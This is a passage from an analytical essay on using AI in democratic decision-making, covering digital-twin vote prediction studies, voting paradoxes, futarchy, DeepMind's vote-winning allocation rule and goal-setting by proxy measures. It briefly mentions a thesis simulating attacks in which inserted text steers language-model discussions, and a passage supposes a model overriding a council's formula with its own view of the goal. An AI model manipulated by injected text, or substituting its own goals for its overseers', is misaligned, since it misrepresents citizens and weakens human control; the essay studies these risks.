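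The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants. They gave each model a short description of a person, such as a liberal man of 26 with a master's degree who lived in Rio de Janeiro, along with a pair of policies and the one that person chose. They then tested the models on the other half, giving only the description and the pair. The best model, Meta's Llama-2, predicted 76.7 per cent of the choices correctly and GPT-3.5 predicted 70.4 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing.

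This is a respectable result, but the test measured how well a model could learn the typical opinions of a kind of person. The models weren't yet twins of particular people, since two liberal 26-year-old men with master's degrees in Rio would get identical predictions, however much they disagreed.

Even so, the models captured more than party loyalty. The researchers compared them with a rule that left-wing participants always pick Lula's policy and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. The models did better than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also predicted 65 to 77 per cent of choices between two policies from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. This supports Hidalgo's complaint that parties make people accept a whole bundle of policies to get the ones they want.

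Adding the model's predictions improved estimates for the whole group most when the researchers had little data. They gave each policy a win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. The win rates from a random 5 per cent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the win rates among all 267. When the researchers added predictions for some of the remaining participants, the figure rose to about 75 per cent. The improvement was larger when the model could use some of a participant's own choices as well as the description. This is much closer to what a twin would do.

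The study also found that all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one, even after the researchers balanced the numbers in each group. In some cases, a model gave the same answer less than 70 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies. The participants were volunteers, so the results don't represent Brazilians in general. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models weren't ready for use in a full system of this kind.

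### Accurate about people, wrong about groups

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, alongside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They used surveys of nearly 11,000 American voters from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The models received each voter's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and level of political attention, and predicted whether the person had voted for the Democrat or the Republican.

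For 2020, Claude correctly predicted the votes of 84.8 per cent of voters and Llama 85.8 per cent. These figures are higher than the Brazilian ones, but the task was easier, since ideology alone reveals a good deal about how someone votes in a two-party contest. Claude is a far more capable model than the small Llama but did no better, so the limit probably lies in the six facts about each voter rather than in the models' ability to reason from them. More personal data might therefore improve accuracy more than a better model would, which is a problem for anyone who wants both accurate twins and privacy.

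The totals were also close. Claude's figure for the Democratic share in 2020 was 3.1 points from the share that voters reported, and Llama's was 1.4 points away. But Claude's figure for men was 10.6 points too low, and its figure for women was 3.5 points too high. Across the three elections, it made the gap between men and women about three times its real size. Both models also put the Democratic share among Native American voters about 14 points too high. The 2020 data included only 89 of them, so the estimate is rough. Because they were under 2 per cent of the sample, an error of that size shifts the total by less than a quarter of a point. But in a vote on a pipeline across tribal land, their opinions would matter far more than their share of the electorate suggests.

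Asking Claude five times didn't correct its mistakes, because it gave the same prediction every time for more than 99 per cent of voters. Telling it to avoid under-representing the voter's racial or ethnic community made its predictions worse. Its error for Native Americans in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

Leaving facts out of the description had mixed effects. Removing gender cut Claude's largest error for men or women by 42 per cent. Removing race took its estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters from within 1 point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. None of these changes affected overall accuracy much, so a designer who looked only at that figure would have no reason to prefer one description to another, even though the choice determines which groups the system misrepresents.

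*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) raises a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Most people score near the average on a trait such as sociability, so a model that predicts the average for everyone makes only small errors, even though it misses how individuals differ. The study found that many models stayed close to such average predictions. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. Personality differs from politics, but predictions of political views have the same problem. If 90 per cent of residents want clean water, a twin that always predicts "yes" is right 90 per cent of the time but misrepresents every dissenter.

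Twins would also have to represent people whom these tests leave out. Qi and colleagues excluded non-voters and supporters of third parties, although Hidalgo proposes twins mainly because most people don't take part. Some people also provide much more data than others. Gudiño and colleagues mention a twin of LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman that learned from many of his books. A care worker who has written no books and rarely posts online would get a much vaguer twin.

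### How small errors reverse a result

Errors can change who wins if the twins are less accurate about one side than the other. When the twins are equally accurate about both sides, their errors pull the result towards 50 per cent, but in a large population the errors won't reverse it as long as the twins are right more often than not. Suppose 52 per cent of a city's residents support a new bus lane and 48 per cent oppose it, and the twins are right about 75 per cent of the people on each side. They correctly count 39 per cent of residents as supporters (0.52 × 0.75) and mistake a quarter of the opponents, another 12 per cent of residents, for supporters (0.48 × 0.25). Reported support is 51 per cent, so the bus lane still wins.

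Now suppose the twins are right about 70 per cent of supporters and 80 per cent of opponents. Their overall accuracy, the usual measure, is still about 75 per cent. But they correctly count only 36.4 per cent of residents as supporters and mistakenly count another 9.6 per cent, so reported support is 46 per cent and the bus lane loses. A much smaller difference would also give the wrong result. With 70 per cent accuracy for supporters, the bus lane loses whenever accuracy for opponents is above about 72 per cent.

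Such gaps are plausible because the models in the Brazilian study predicted some groups better than others. On a question that divided liberals from conservatives, a system better at recognising liberals would tend to undercount the conservative side.

Officials could estimate the twins' error rates by polling a random sample of residents and comparing their answers with the twins' predictions, then use those rates to correct the total. If the twins count 70 per cent of supporters and 20 per cent of opponents as supporters, the reported 46 per cent becomes (46 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20), or 52 per cent. This might be more precise than a small poll alone. But the error rates would change with each question, so officials would have to keep running the polls that twins were supposed to make unnecessary. The correction also leaves the individual votes wrong, so it can't help a resident whose twin voted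 against her views.

### When perfect predictions don't settle the matter

Better models and more data could shrink these errors, so suppose the twins predict everyone perfectly. Suppose also that the residents split into three equal groups, each with one of the three sets of weights from the bus-plan example. The group that cares most about travel time ranks the plans A, B, C. The group that cares most about access ranks them B, C, A, and the group that cares most about emissions ranks them C, A, B.

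Two groups out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each resident ranks the plans consistently. Whichever plan the city chooses, a two-thirds majority would rather have a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

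The city therefore needs some other way to combine the rankings, and the choice determines the winner.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority votes on every pair | No winner |
| A against B, then the winner against C | C |
| B against C, then the winner against A | A |
| C against A, then the winner against B | B |
| Highest average score | C |
| Highest win rate, as in the Brazilian study | Three-way tie |
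| Highest win rate, after adding a slightly worse copy of A | A |

Whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. In the last row, someone proposes a copy of plan A with slightly slower buses, which every group ranks just below A. No group changes its ranking of the other plans, but A now has an extra rival that it always beats. A wins six of its nine comparisons, while C wins five and B wins four. A person who controls the list of options can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's data.

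Averaging the three groups' scores gives the same totals as weighting the three aims equally, so C wins again. This result has some appeal, because the least satisfied group under C is better off than the least satisfied group under any other plan. But averaging assumes that a point of satisfaction means the same in every group. If the model inferred from angry posts about traffic that the travel-time group cared three times as strongly as the others, and tripled the weight of its scores, plan A would win. Some residents would call that fair because strong feelings should count for more, while others would say it rewards complaining.

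The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty is general. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of a few modest conditions that it arguably should. The rule should work for any combination of rankings and always produce a consistent order. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should place it higher. The order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, which rules out the trick with the copy of plan A. And no single person's ranking should always prevail.

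The theorem does not apply to averages, because they use the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, but then somebody has to decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. This problem counts against the idea that enough data would make the political choice disappear, though not against twins in particular, since ordinary elections face it too. A community that reads its goals from data has still chosen a rule, and it should debate that rule openly.

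Letting twins negotiate instead of vote wouldn't avoid this, because someone has to decide which twin makes the first offer and how many must agree. Negotiation also creates a new risk. If twins read one another's arguments, a well-written paragraph could change their votes without their owners ever noticing. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that builds on the Brazilian study, simulates attacks on discussions run by language models, in which inserted text tries to promote one opinion, suppress another or steer the group towards a particular agreement.

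### What behaviour leaves out

Lechterman objects that online behaviour often reflects vices and impulses instead of what people value. Someone who stays up until two reading about disasters may wish she didn't, and would be dismayed if the government took the habit as evidence of what she wants it to do. Innerarity describes this as the difference between what people want and what they want to want. He argues that when systems satisfy desires so conveniently, people have less reason to reflect on those desires.

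A defender of data democracy could reply that words can mislead too. People can tell a pollster that they support local shops without spending any money in them. Behavioural data can show that a resident who calls buses essential has not taken one for years. People can also vote on impulse. A good model might learn to distinguish habits that people are happy with from those they are trying to break.

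The reply works for some private wants, but a political goal binds everyone, and people can reasonably want rules that differ from their own behaviour. Suppose a resident drives to work every day. If she alone gave up her car, her journey would take longer and the roads would be just as crowded. She might still vote for a charge on driving, because it would apply to everyone else too and the buses would run faster. Her car's location data shows what she does under the present rules, but not which rules she would choose. She may also drive only because the council closed her bus route, in which case the system would treat the effect of an old policy as support for it.

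If people knew the system was monitoring them, they might also change their behaviour. A campaign group could ask its members to ride buses they didn't need or search for phrases they didn't care about. Others might avoid looking up a medical condition in case the search affected policy. These changes would make the data less reliable and people less free.

Some preferences are sincere but unreasonable. Lechterman asks whether a system should treat preferences based on ignorance or hatred the same as others. Ballots don't filter these out either, and a data democracy could have a constitution and courts to protect people's rights. But if the designers removed hateful preferences from the data before counting, they would be deciding which opinions were legitimate, and voters might never learn which ones they had removed.

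### Opinions that change

Many people don't have a settled view on bus funding until somebody argues with them about it. Lechterman argues that the neglect of debate is an even more basic fault in both proposals, because people develop and test their preferences by exchanging reasons in public. In the interview with UOC, Innerarity says that merely adding up interests often harms the people concerned or leads to worse results than they could have reached.

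Hidalgo replies that twins could start debates. If they voted against a bill that parliament had passed, people would want to know why. He also thinks compromise would still be possible. If 30 per cent of twins supported a bill, 25 per cent opposed it and 45 per cent abstained, its authors would have to rewrite it until it won enough support.

The reply is fair when applied to his trials. Critics should also compare twins with the debates citizens actually have, which most people avoid. But the case for replacing votes with predictions is weaker. Low support can show that a bill needs rewriting, but not what would satisfy its opponents. At a public meeting, a resident might learn that the village mainly needs one late bus on Thursdays and drop her objection to the whole plan. Her old data could not have contained an opinion about a compromise that nobody had yet suggested.

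People also change their minds without a debate. Suppose a man has opposed cycle lanes for twenty years and starts to support them when his daughter begins cycling to school. His twin has twenty years of evidence for his old view and perhaps a week for the new one. The studies of Brazilian and American participants compared predictions with choices that people had already made, so their accuracy figures don't show how quickly a twin's predictions would adjust to such a change. A twin could be accurate in an ordinary year and still fail when opinion turned.

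Elections are slow to register changes too, and a voter who regrets her choice may have to wait four or five years. But her previous votes carry no weight in the next election, so she can freely abandon a party she has supported all her life. Designers could give a twin's owner some of this freedom by having the twin discard old preferences, and Hidalgo asks whether stated preferences should have an expiry date. If they expired after a year, the owner would have to state them again, which would take up some of the time the twin was supposed to save.

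### Twins that citizens can overrule

Innerarity mainly objects that a democracy of recommendations replaces the citizen's explicit will with the implicit will of the consumer. In the UOC interview, he insists that "what people want depends on what they say they want", not on what others infer. This objection applies even when the inference is accurate. If a system correctly predicted that a woman would vote for plan B, she still would not have voted for it. She might have wanted to make the decision herself, or to stay silent in protest.

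Susskind's version of data democracy is hard to defend against this charge, because a citizen has no vote of her own to inspect and change. Hidalgo's twins are easier to defend, because their owner can see a prediction, correct it, choose another algorithm or withdraw her data. If she reads the twin's proposed vote and approves it, she has expressed her will explicitly, though the suggestion may have swayed her.

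The twin's mistakes go uncorrected when the citizen doesn't check its votes. Suppose parliament votes on 100 bills a year and she checks her twin's vote on five. If the twin is right 75 per cent of the time, it will cast about 24 wrong votes among the other 95. Hidalgo proposed twins because people don't have time for hundreds of decisions, but they won't have time to check hundreds of predictions either, and anyone who did could vote directly.

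A twin could save her time by asking her only when its prediction was uncertain, but the American study suggests that this would be hard to do well. Claude was wrong about roughly 15 per cent of voters in 2020, although it almost always gave the same answer when the researchers repeated the question. A designer who took consistency as a sign of confidence would therefore miss most of the errors. A better test of confidence might exist, but designers would have to show that it worked for minorities as well as for typical voters.

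It would be unfair to reject twins merely because people wouldn't check them, since most voters don't follow how their member of parliament votes either. Hidalgo points out that if every twin copied the local member's votes, the result would be the same as representative democracy. But the member has to defend her votes in public, and opponents and journalists look for ones that could embarrass her. A twin's votes are private in Hidalgo's scheme, which protects its owner but also means that nobody else will notice when the twin misrepresents the owner's views. Publishing the votes would end the secret ballot. Even a private record carries a risk that an unrecorded vote does not, because an employer or a violent husband could demand to see it.

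The charge is much weaker if silence never counts as consent. A twin could prepare votes that take effect only when its owner approves them, and count her as abstaining otherwise. She could also give it standing instructions, such as to oppose any bill that closes a rural bus route. An instruction she has written is much closer to her explicit will than a view inferred from her shopping. Participation would probably fall back towards the levels Hidalgo complains about, though perhaps not all the way, since approving a prepared vote takes less effort than reading a bill.

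Overruling a twin also gives a citizen control over only one vote. She can change her twin's ranking of the three bus plans, but not the list of plans or the rule that combines the rankings, and the goal depends on these too. Innerarity's requirement that citizens authorise decisions therefore applies to the list and the rule as well, however much a government knows about individual preferences. Citizens could authorise a system of twins in a referendum, after arguing about how it should combine rankings and who may propose options. They would have to make that decision themselves, because their twins would have no authority to vote before then.

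## The argument for voting on goals and leaving the means to machines

Citizens who have no time to judge every bus plan could vote on what they want the buses to achieve and let specialists or machines work out how. People with a mandate would still set the goals, as Innerarity requires, and voters would not have to study timetables. The proposal works only if a society can settle its goals without also choosing the means.

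### Citizens choose the aims

The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens define a society's aims and legislators devise the means. Jason Brennan quotes the proposal in *Values Only Voting* (2017) and explains the reason for it: citizens would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science to know the best means.

Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, grants that some people think about aims better than others do, but argues that a pluralistic society has no uncontroversial way of identifying them. He therefore wants citizens to choose the aims in a process that gives everyone equal power.

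That choice is demanding because citizens have to settle both their values and the trade-offs between them, precisely enough to guide policy. In the bus example, residents would set the weights on travel time, access and emissions. They could also add procedural values, such as requiring a public hearing before the council closes a route. They could not choose aims that conflict with democracy or basic liberal rights.

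Critics of democracy doubt that ordinary voters know enough even to choose goals. Christiano replies that people depend on other people's knowledge all the time. Most drivers don't understand their cars, but they can still get around because they can rely on mechanics. Voters can likewise take cues from others, if the cues are good.

Christiano considers his model incomplete because citizens also need reasonable confidence that the state is pursuing the aims they chose. Without that confidence, they can't rethink an aim after seeing its results. Gaining it requires factual knowledge, which affluent and educated people tend to have more of. He argues that a stronger voice for workers in their firms would help spread that knowledge. Machines could widen this gap in knowledge if they produced policies faster than most residents, or the groups they rely on, could check them.

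### Betting on the means

The economist Robin Hanson would move the choice of means from legislators to speculators. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, he argues that governments often adopt policies that well-informed people could have told them were harmful. Putting those people in charge wouldn't solve the problem, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts.

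Under futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which might start from GDP and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. A proposal would become law whenever prices in a betting market clearly indicated that it would raise expected welfare. The traders need not be human, and once the representatives had defined the measure, market prices would determine policy without another vote.

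Suppose the city council defines a welfare score from 0 to 100, which a statistics office will calculate in five years. The city opens two markets where traders can buy and sell a contract that will pay €1 for each point. Trades in one count only if the city adopts plan B, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't.

If the contract costs €62 in the first market and €58 in the second, traders apparently expect plan B to raise the score by four points, so the city adopts it. The city then cancels every trade in the second market and returns the money. Five years later, the office calculates a score of 66. Someone who bought at €62 gains €4, and the seller loses €4.

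Hanson expects the prices to be accurate because ignorant traders lose money and leave, while anyone who spots an error can profit by correcting it. He points out that racetrack odds are more accurate than experts' predictions, and that betting markets at Hewlett-Packard consistently beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. But people in those markets were predicting events that their bets did not decide.

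### Correlation and cause

The two prices show what traders expect if the city adopts the plan and if it doesn't. The difference between them may not be the plan's effect. Suppose the plan would lower the score by two points in all circumstances. If a large employer moves to the city, the score will be 70 without the plan and 68 with it. If the employer stays away, the score will be 50 without the plan and 48 with it. Traders think the employer has an even chance of coming, but the council already knows whether it will, and is more willing to spend money on buses in good times. The council will adopt the plan with a probability of 80 per cent if the employer is coming and 20 per cent if not.

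If the council adopts the plan, traders can infer that the employer is probably coming. The contract is therefore worth 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 48 = 64 in the market that assumes adoption and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54 in the other, so a harmful plan appears ten points better than doing nothing.

A council that had to follow the prices couldn't cause this error, since its private knowledge would no longer affect the decision. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that even then, the prices wouldn't measure the causal effect of each option. In one example, coin A has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads on each flip. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59 per cent chance that this side is heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancel all bets on the other coin.

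Coin A is the better choice, but a sensible bettor will pay more for coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, she'll win, and if they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and she'll get her money back. She can therefore ignore the bad case when she bids. Bolton Bailey ran a version of this as a real market, and participants bid coin B well above coin A until Bailey revealed the truth about B a day before the close.

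In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices mislead. He says he has known about the problem since 1999, and that it arises only when new information comes out between trading and the decision. An organisation can avoid this by announcing a decision just before making it and letting people with inside information trade. It can also make some decisions at random, because a coin toss reveals nothing about the council's private knowledge or the city's prospects. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can include "wait" as an option.

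These remedies seem sound in theory, so "fundamental" is too strong a word, but they would be awkward for a government. A city that randomised would sometimes have to adopt a plan that nearly everyone expected to do harm. Inside traders would also be risky, since an official who had bet on a low score would have a reason to run the buses badly. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* describes suspiciously well-timed bets on American military action in Venezuela and Iran, and quotes a senator who thinks it likely that people deciding on war had money on the outcome. It also reports that gamblers threatened a reporter because the wording of his story would settle their bets. The statisticians who calculated a nation's welfare score would have to withstand far more pressure than that.

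Some traders could also profit from making the city choose badly. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that this can happen in certain decision markets even when the trader knows everything relevant and doesn't care which option wins. Suppose plan A would bring a score of 60 and its contract costs €60, while plan B would bring a score of 58 and its contract costs €50. A trader who pushes B's price up to €58 earns nothing, because the city still picks A and cancels her trades. If she keeps buying until B's contract costs €61 and nobody reacts in time, the city picks B. She makes money on the contracts she bought below €58 and loses a little on the rest.

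### Futarchy in practice

Thirty years after first posting the proposal, Hanson (2026) says in *My Best Idea* that organisations have begun to try it only in the last few years. One of the better documented trials took place at Optimism, a blockchain network whose token holders help decide how it spends its funds. In 2025 its forecasters and its Grants Council, a human committee, each chose five of the same 22 projects to receive grants.

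Forecasters estimated how much each project would raise "total value locked", the value of the assets people deposit in its applications, over 84 days if it received the grant. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that more than 400 people took part, most from outside its usual governance circles. The forecasters and the council agreed on two of the five projects.

The market's choices did better on this measure, but Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes the lead to one outlier, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked just below its cutoff. The forecasts were also poor. A participant in Optimism's discussion compared a predicted gain of about $239 million with an actual gain of about $31 million, and suspected that rising asset prices explained much of the actual gain. The trial used play money, with prizes for the best forecasters, so nobody faced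 the losses that are supposed to drive ignorant traders out of Hanson's markets.

In Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, another participant objected to the goal. The critic argued that total value locked was a bad proxy for a good grant because the contest counted some projects as successes even though the council had marked them down for using their grants inefficiently. The forecasters could not act on that objection, since they could win only by predicting total value locked.

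A token organisation that follows prices automatically also invites blackmail. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a hypothetical company that asks for a $500,000 grant in return for services worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its support if the organisation refuses. The threat lowers the organisation's expected value if it refuses, so the markets favour paying. The prices are right given the threat, but an organisation known for never paying might not have been threatened at all, and a market that compares only "pay" with "refuse" leaves that out. A commenter replies that traders would mark the organisation down heavily for giving in, because they'd expect more demands.

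The article's solution is to have trusted reviewers reject abusive proposals before trading starts, which puts people back in charge of which proposals reach the market. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) raises a related worry that a few people may decide a market's design and the values built into it, even if the members formally approve it. Hanson would have elected representatives choose the values, but whoever drafts the exact formula would have a good deal of power over those values.

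### A rule trained to win votes

A machine can also learn the means directly. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system at DeepMind to share out money in a game. In each group of four players, one received 10 coins a round and the other three received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group. The players decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a "referee" divided it among them.

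The obvious rules for dividing the fund all have drawbacks. Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing. Returning each person's own contribution with its growth encourages everyone to invest but preserves the initial inequality. Paying people according to the fraction of their coins they contribute helps poor players more, but it gives the rich player less reason to contribute, so the fund shrinks.

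The researchers first trained neural networks to play and vote like the people in earlier games. The system then tested rules on these simulated players and adjusted its own rule to win more of their votes. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the machine's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money.

| Rival to the machine's rule | Votes for the machine's rule |
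|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Each player's own contribution, with growth | 60.8% |
| Payment by fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| Human referees, in one unequal version of the game | 63.3% |

The human referees had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they won. The machine's rule resembled paying players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to those who put in less than about half. Where starting wealth was most unequal, the machine's rule won 47.4 per cent of the vote and did no better than its closest rival.

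The human training data made a difference. The researchers also trained a rule on simulated players who only maximised their own returns. In the unequal games, that rule favoured the three poorer players and neglected the rich one, who soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Of the participants, 57.2 per cent preferred the rule that the system had learned from human behaviour.

The experiment shows that a machine can find a popular policy that people might not have designed themselves. It is weaker evidence for separating goals from means, because the researchers chose the goal, winning votes, and the players never voted on how much equality they wanted. The players played under two complete rules and chose one, so they judged ends and means together. The game also had one rich player and at most three poor ones, whereas a society has minorities that a vote-maximising rule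 could exploit. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and reject "AI government", leaving implementation to elected representatives.

In a follow-up study published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Koster and other researchers trained a system to manage a resource that players shared, this time to maximise the players' total return instead of their votes. By studying what the system had learned, the researchers wrote a simpler rule that they could explain, and players preferred it. So when a machine finds a good method, people don't have to leave the machine to carry it out.

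### A budget with three targets

Ukraine's digital ministry has described a more direct use of the division of labour. The government is testing AI that reviews its decisions, according to an interview with the acting minister, Oleksandr Borniakov, that the news site 24tv relayed in 2026. For each decision, the system produces a table showing who stands to gain, such as the state, an industrial group or a particular business, and whether the effects on citizens and on businesses are positive, neutral or negative. The ministry wants the prime minister and the speaker of parliament to eventually receive such a briefing on every bill and Cabinet decision before approval.

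Borniakov's ministry also thinks it is technically possible to ask a model for a national budget that would deliver 2 per cent growth, preserve military spending and raise soldiers' pay. Officials stress that the system is still being tested and makes mistakes, and that a human always makes the final decision.

The three targets leave most of the budget open. A government could meet them by freezing pensions, raising income tax or borrowing from the next generation. A model that returned a single budget would determine whether pensioners, workers or children paid, although its instructions mentioned none of them. Officials could ask for several budgets and let parliament choose, but parliament would then be voting on means as well as ends. Officials could also add a target for pensions, but they would then need one for schools, and would eventually write most of the budget themselves.

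The American philosopher John Dewey argued that people can't value an end sensibly without considering what it takes to reach it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used Charles Lamb's comic story of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want pork. Their goal is clear and their method works, but they never ask whether pork is worth a house. Dewey saw the ends people have in view as provisional plans, which they should revise as they learn what they would have to give up to achieve them.

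A supporter of futarchy can answer that the welfare score should include the value of houses. An optimiser using that score would leave the houses standing. So Dewey's story is an objection to pursuing one end in isolation, but perhaps not to pursuing a complete list of weighted ends.

Henry Richardson, a philosopher at Georgetown University, argues that people often deliberate by specifying an end, which means working out what it requires in the case before them. A longer list doesn't solve this problem. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) he applied the argument to public administration. Legislatures pass laws with vague purposes, and the officials who carry them out have to decide what those purposes require.

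Suppose residents vote to prioritize "access for poor districts". Planners must then decide whether access means a nearby stop, a quick journey to the hospital or a bus home for cleaners who finish work at two in the morning. The vote didn't cover the cleaners because nobody had thought of them, and planners may notice them only while comparing draft timetables. Whoever decides whether the cleaners count is helping to set the goal, even if the decision looks like part of designing the routes.

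This means citizens cannot finish setting the goals and then leave the rest to machines. Authority could still be divided, with the planners or a machine reporting that the goal was ambiguous and the council settling what it meant. Christiano also expects citizens to rethink their aims when they see the results. But the arrangement saves voters less work than it first seemed to, and it depends on somebody recognising that a question about timetables is a question about goals.

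### The empty buses

A formula can settle the meaning of access in advance, but it has to use a proxy. Suppose the council defines access as the share of poor households within 400 metres of a bus stop. With the same budget, a machine can design either of these networks:

| Network | Poor households near a stop | Buses a day at a typical stop | Poor residents who travel by bus each day |
|---|---|---|---|
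| Frequent routes to jobs and the hospital | 55% | 60 | 3,000 |
| Thin routes through every estate | 95% | 2 | 150 |

The second network scores much higher on the council's measure, even though its buses run nearly empty because few people can plan their day around two departures.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) gives the usual summary: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Stops near poor households may once have been a reasonable sign of good service, since planners put stops where they intended to run useful buses. If a machine is scored only on the stops, its score no longer depends on whether useful buses serve them.

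The council could require at least one bus an hour at every stop. The machine might then send buses in short loops around each estate without reaching the hospital. If the council counted passengers instead, the machine could serve only the poor district nearest the centre, where passengers are cheapest to carry. Each fix prevents one absurd result, but it is also another decision about what access means, which the formula was supposed to settle.

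Accurate predictions don't solve this problem. In a futarchy, a trader who foresaw the empty buses would still bet on the second network if the welfare score counted stops, because the score determines her winnings. A bigger and better-informed market would select that network more reliably. The law also applies to human officials, who have often met a target while missing its purpose, but a planner might be embarrassed to propose a network that nobody would use.

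A current language model that knew the purpose of the measure would probably see the problem too. It could point out that the buses would be empty and suggest the first network. That would be much better than maximising the number of stops at the expense of the measure's purpose, but the model would be replacing the council's formula with its own understanding of access, and so taking over part of the choice of goals. The council can limit this by making the model report the conflict and wait for an answer.

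### Agreements that leave the aim vague

Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that having to state objectives explicitly may expose trade-offs that policy had obscured. Politicians sometimes have good reasons to obscure them. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an "incompletely theorised agreement" when people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons for it. One person may want to protect an endangered species for its own sake, another for its possible medical uses and a third because God made it. They can pass a law together as long as nobody insists on settling whose reason is correct.

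Coyle's article for Brookings gives an example from the pandemic. A government can lend money to struggling businesses under fixed criteria without deciding whether its aim is to save jobs or to get the money back. A simple program could apply those criteria without that decision, but a system that searched for the best set of loans would need it. So a fragile compromise can survive automation if the machine follows the agreed rule, but it breaks down if people ask the machine to optimise.

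Scholars who welcome explicit objectives argue that officials who have to write one down can no longer rely on a vague phrase such as "fair and efficient", and that the public can challenge what they wrote. Coyle gives the example of bail, citing a model in which an algorithm would detain far fewer people than judges do with no increase in reoffending, although it might refuse bail to a higher proportion of people from minorities. If the objective is explicit, a legislature can add a condition that equal proportions of different groups receive bail, and see how that affects detention and reoffending. A judge's unstated priorities are much harder to identify and change.

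The argument from honesty is strongest where the state acts against individuals. In the Dutch benefits scandal and Robodebt, nobody had publicly stated how many innocent people either government was prepared to pursue to recover money. A written figure would have given opponents something to attack before the demands for repayment went out, though they might still have lost.

Honesty can also hurt the losing side. Suppose the village and the treasury have agreed to keep one evening bus, the village because it promised the bus to its residents and the treasury because the bus is cheap. Once the city demands a weight for "keeping promises to villages", the treasury may insist on zero, and the village may lose a bus that nobody had objected to. A council can reasonably leave such a bargain vague, but it has a much weaker case for doing so when the people who lose out took no part in the bargain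 and can't see the rule.

### Why people tolerate central banks

The government sets the Bank of England's goal, 2 per cent inflation, and the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee chooses the means by setting interest rates. But the separation isn't complete. When inflation passed 11 per cent in October 2022, the target included no timetable for bringing it down. Raising rates faster would have put more jobs and mortgages at risk, while moving more slowly would have let rising prices reduce the value of wages further. The committee's choice of pace was partly a choice about who would bear the harm. The law also gives the committee a secondary aim of supporting growth and employment, but doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

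The arrangement is tolerable largely because the goal is narrow and other people can check whether it has been met. The Office for National Statistics, which doesn't set interest rates, calculates inflation and publishes it every month. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor has to explain why in a public letter to the chancellor. Committee members put their names to their votes and answer questions in parliament.

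The Bank also has few instruments. It can make borrowing more expensive, but it can't cut pensions or close a bus route to lower inflation. The government restates the target every year, parliament can change the law, and the Treasury has a reserve power to instruct the Bank in an emergency. A bad target can still do a lot of damage, including putting people out of work, but elected politicians can correct it without first having to regain control of the state.

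König and Wenzelburger's conditions, a stable objective and regular situations, fit this job fairly well in ordinary years but fit Hanson's national welfare score much less well. The score would have to cover nearly everything people value, the market could select almost any law to raise it, and the result might take years to measure. Disagreements about the score would be about what makes a country good to live in, rather than about one number, as they are with inflation.

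The city could delegate its bus timetable on terms closer to the Bank's. The council would set the budget and the weights, an outside body would survey current and former passengers, and a named transport director would answer for the results. The machine could redesign routes within those limits but would have to refer closures and ambiguous cases to the council. Residents would judge the goals partly by riding the buses, and if they said the goals were wrong, the council would have to reconsider the weights.

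## The argument for using AI to help citizens agree on goals

Residents need to reach some agreement on how to weigh travel time, access and emissions before they can give a city those weights, and this takes a lot of discussion. When Americans objected to the formula for allocating donor kidneys, patients, doctors and the public argued for many years before settling on one that weighs ten factors. Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who recount this case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), hope that AI could speed up such consultations. On this view, a machine may draft, summarise and suggest, but citizens decide what to adopt.

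This approach respects the explicit will that Innerarity found missing from data democracy, because people state their opinions in words and see the text that comes back. But the person who writes a committee's draft has more influence than the other members, and a machine that writes every draft could end up setting the goals while citizens only approve them.

### Inside and outside the formal decision

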